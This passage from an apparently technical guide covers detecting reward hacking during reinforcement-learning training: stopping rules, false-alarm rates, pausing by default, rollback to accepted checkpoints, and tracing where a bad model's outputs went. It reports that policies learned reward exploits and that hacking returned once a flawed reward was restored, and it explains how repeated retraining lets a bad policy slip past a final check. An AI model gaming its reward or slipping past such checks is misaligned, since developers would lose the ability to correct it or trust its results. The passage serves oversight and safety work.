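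The share of latent-distance outliers, which Miao and colleagues track, is another indicator that takes little compute. But if the same distance is also the penalty, the share adds no information beyond the second trace.

### When to stop, and what to do next

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the statistic, the sampling plan and the uncertainty calculation before inspecting a new release. The same practice suits training, since a developer who sees a rising reward will be tempted to explain away a bad reading. A reasonable set of rules would be:

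- Pause and collect labels if the held-out score falls at two consecutive checks while the proxy reward rises.
- Stop if blind judgments are significantly worse than at the last accepted checkpoint or an early one.
- Stop if raters find any severe failure.
- Stop at the planned limit on steps or KL divergence, even if every trace looks good.

Requiring two consecutive readings prevents many false alarms. If each of 50 checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, stopping on a single reading would interrupt 92% of healthy runs, while stopping only on two in a row would interrupt about 11%. These figures assume independent readings. Neighboring readings of a slowly changing trace are usually correlated, so the 11% figure would be higher in practice.

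OpenAI's rules for security alerts make pausing the default. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that after a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that the company's September guidelines call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and for several senior managers to have a veto over a run. Pausing by default also makes sense when a held-out score falls, because the run can resume from a saved checkpoint if the labels show no problem.

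If the labels confirm a problem, the developer has to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. The one just before the alarm may already contain the exploit, so the last checkpoint that passed the blind judgments is a safer choice, and the base model is safer still. Beigi and colleagues found that visible hacking stopped when they switched to a correct reward, but the policy could still identify loopholes, and hacking returned rapidly once they restored the flawed reward. Correcting the reward and continuing to train a policy that has learned an exploit could leave it ready to exploit the next flaw.

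OpenAI did something similar on a larger scale with GPT-6.1 Astra. It cancelled the release after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to start new reinforcement learning runs from the same base model.

The next step is to label responses written between the accepted checkpoint and the alarm, since these include both good responses and early forms of the exploit. The penalty trace helps show what to fix. If the penalty rose along with the failures, a larger penalty weight may be enough. If it stayed low, the reward model and the detector both need retraining on the new labels, followed by a new search for joint failures.

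The developer also needs to find out where the bad checkpoint's outputs went. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should have a way to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo the effects. This is especially important with a novelty penalty, because the detector will score the exploit as familiar if the exploit is in its reference data.

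Repeated attempts make the final check less reliable, much as drawing more samples in best-of-n makes a reward model less reliable. If the check misses a bad policy 5% of the time and the developer keeps retraining until one passes, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten bad policies will pass, assuming the misses are independent. To keep that chance near 5%, the check could miss only 0.5% of bad policies. The developer should count the failed attempts and make the final check stricter as they add up.
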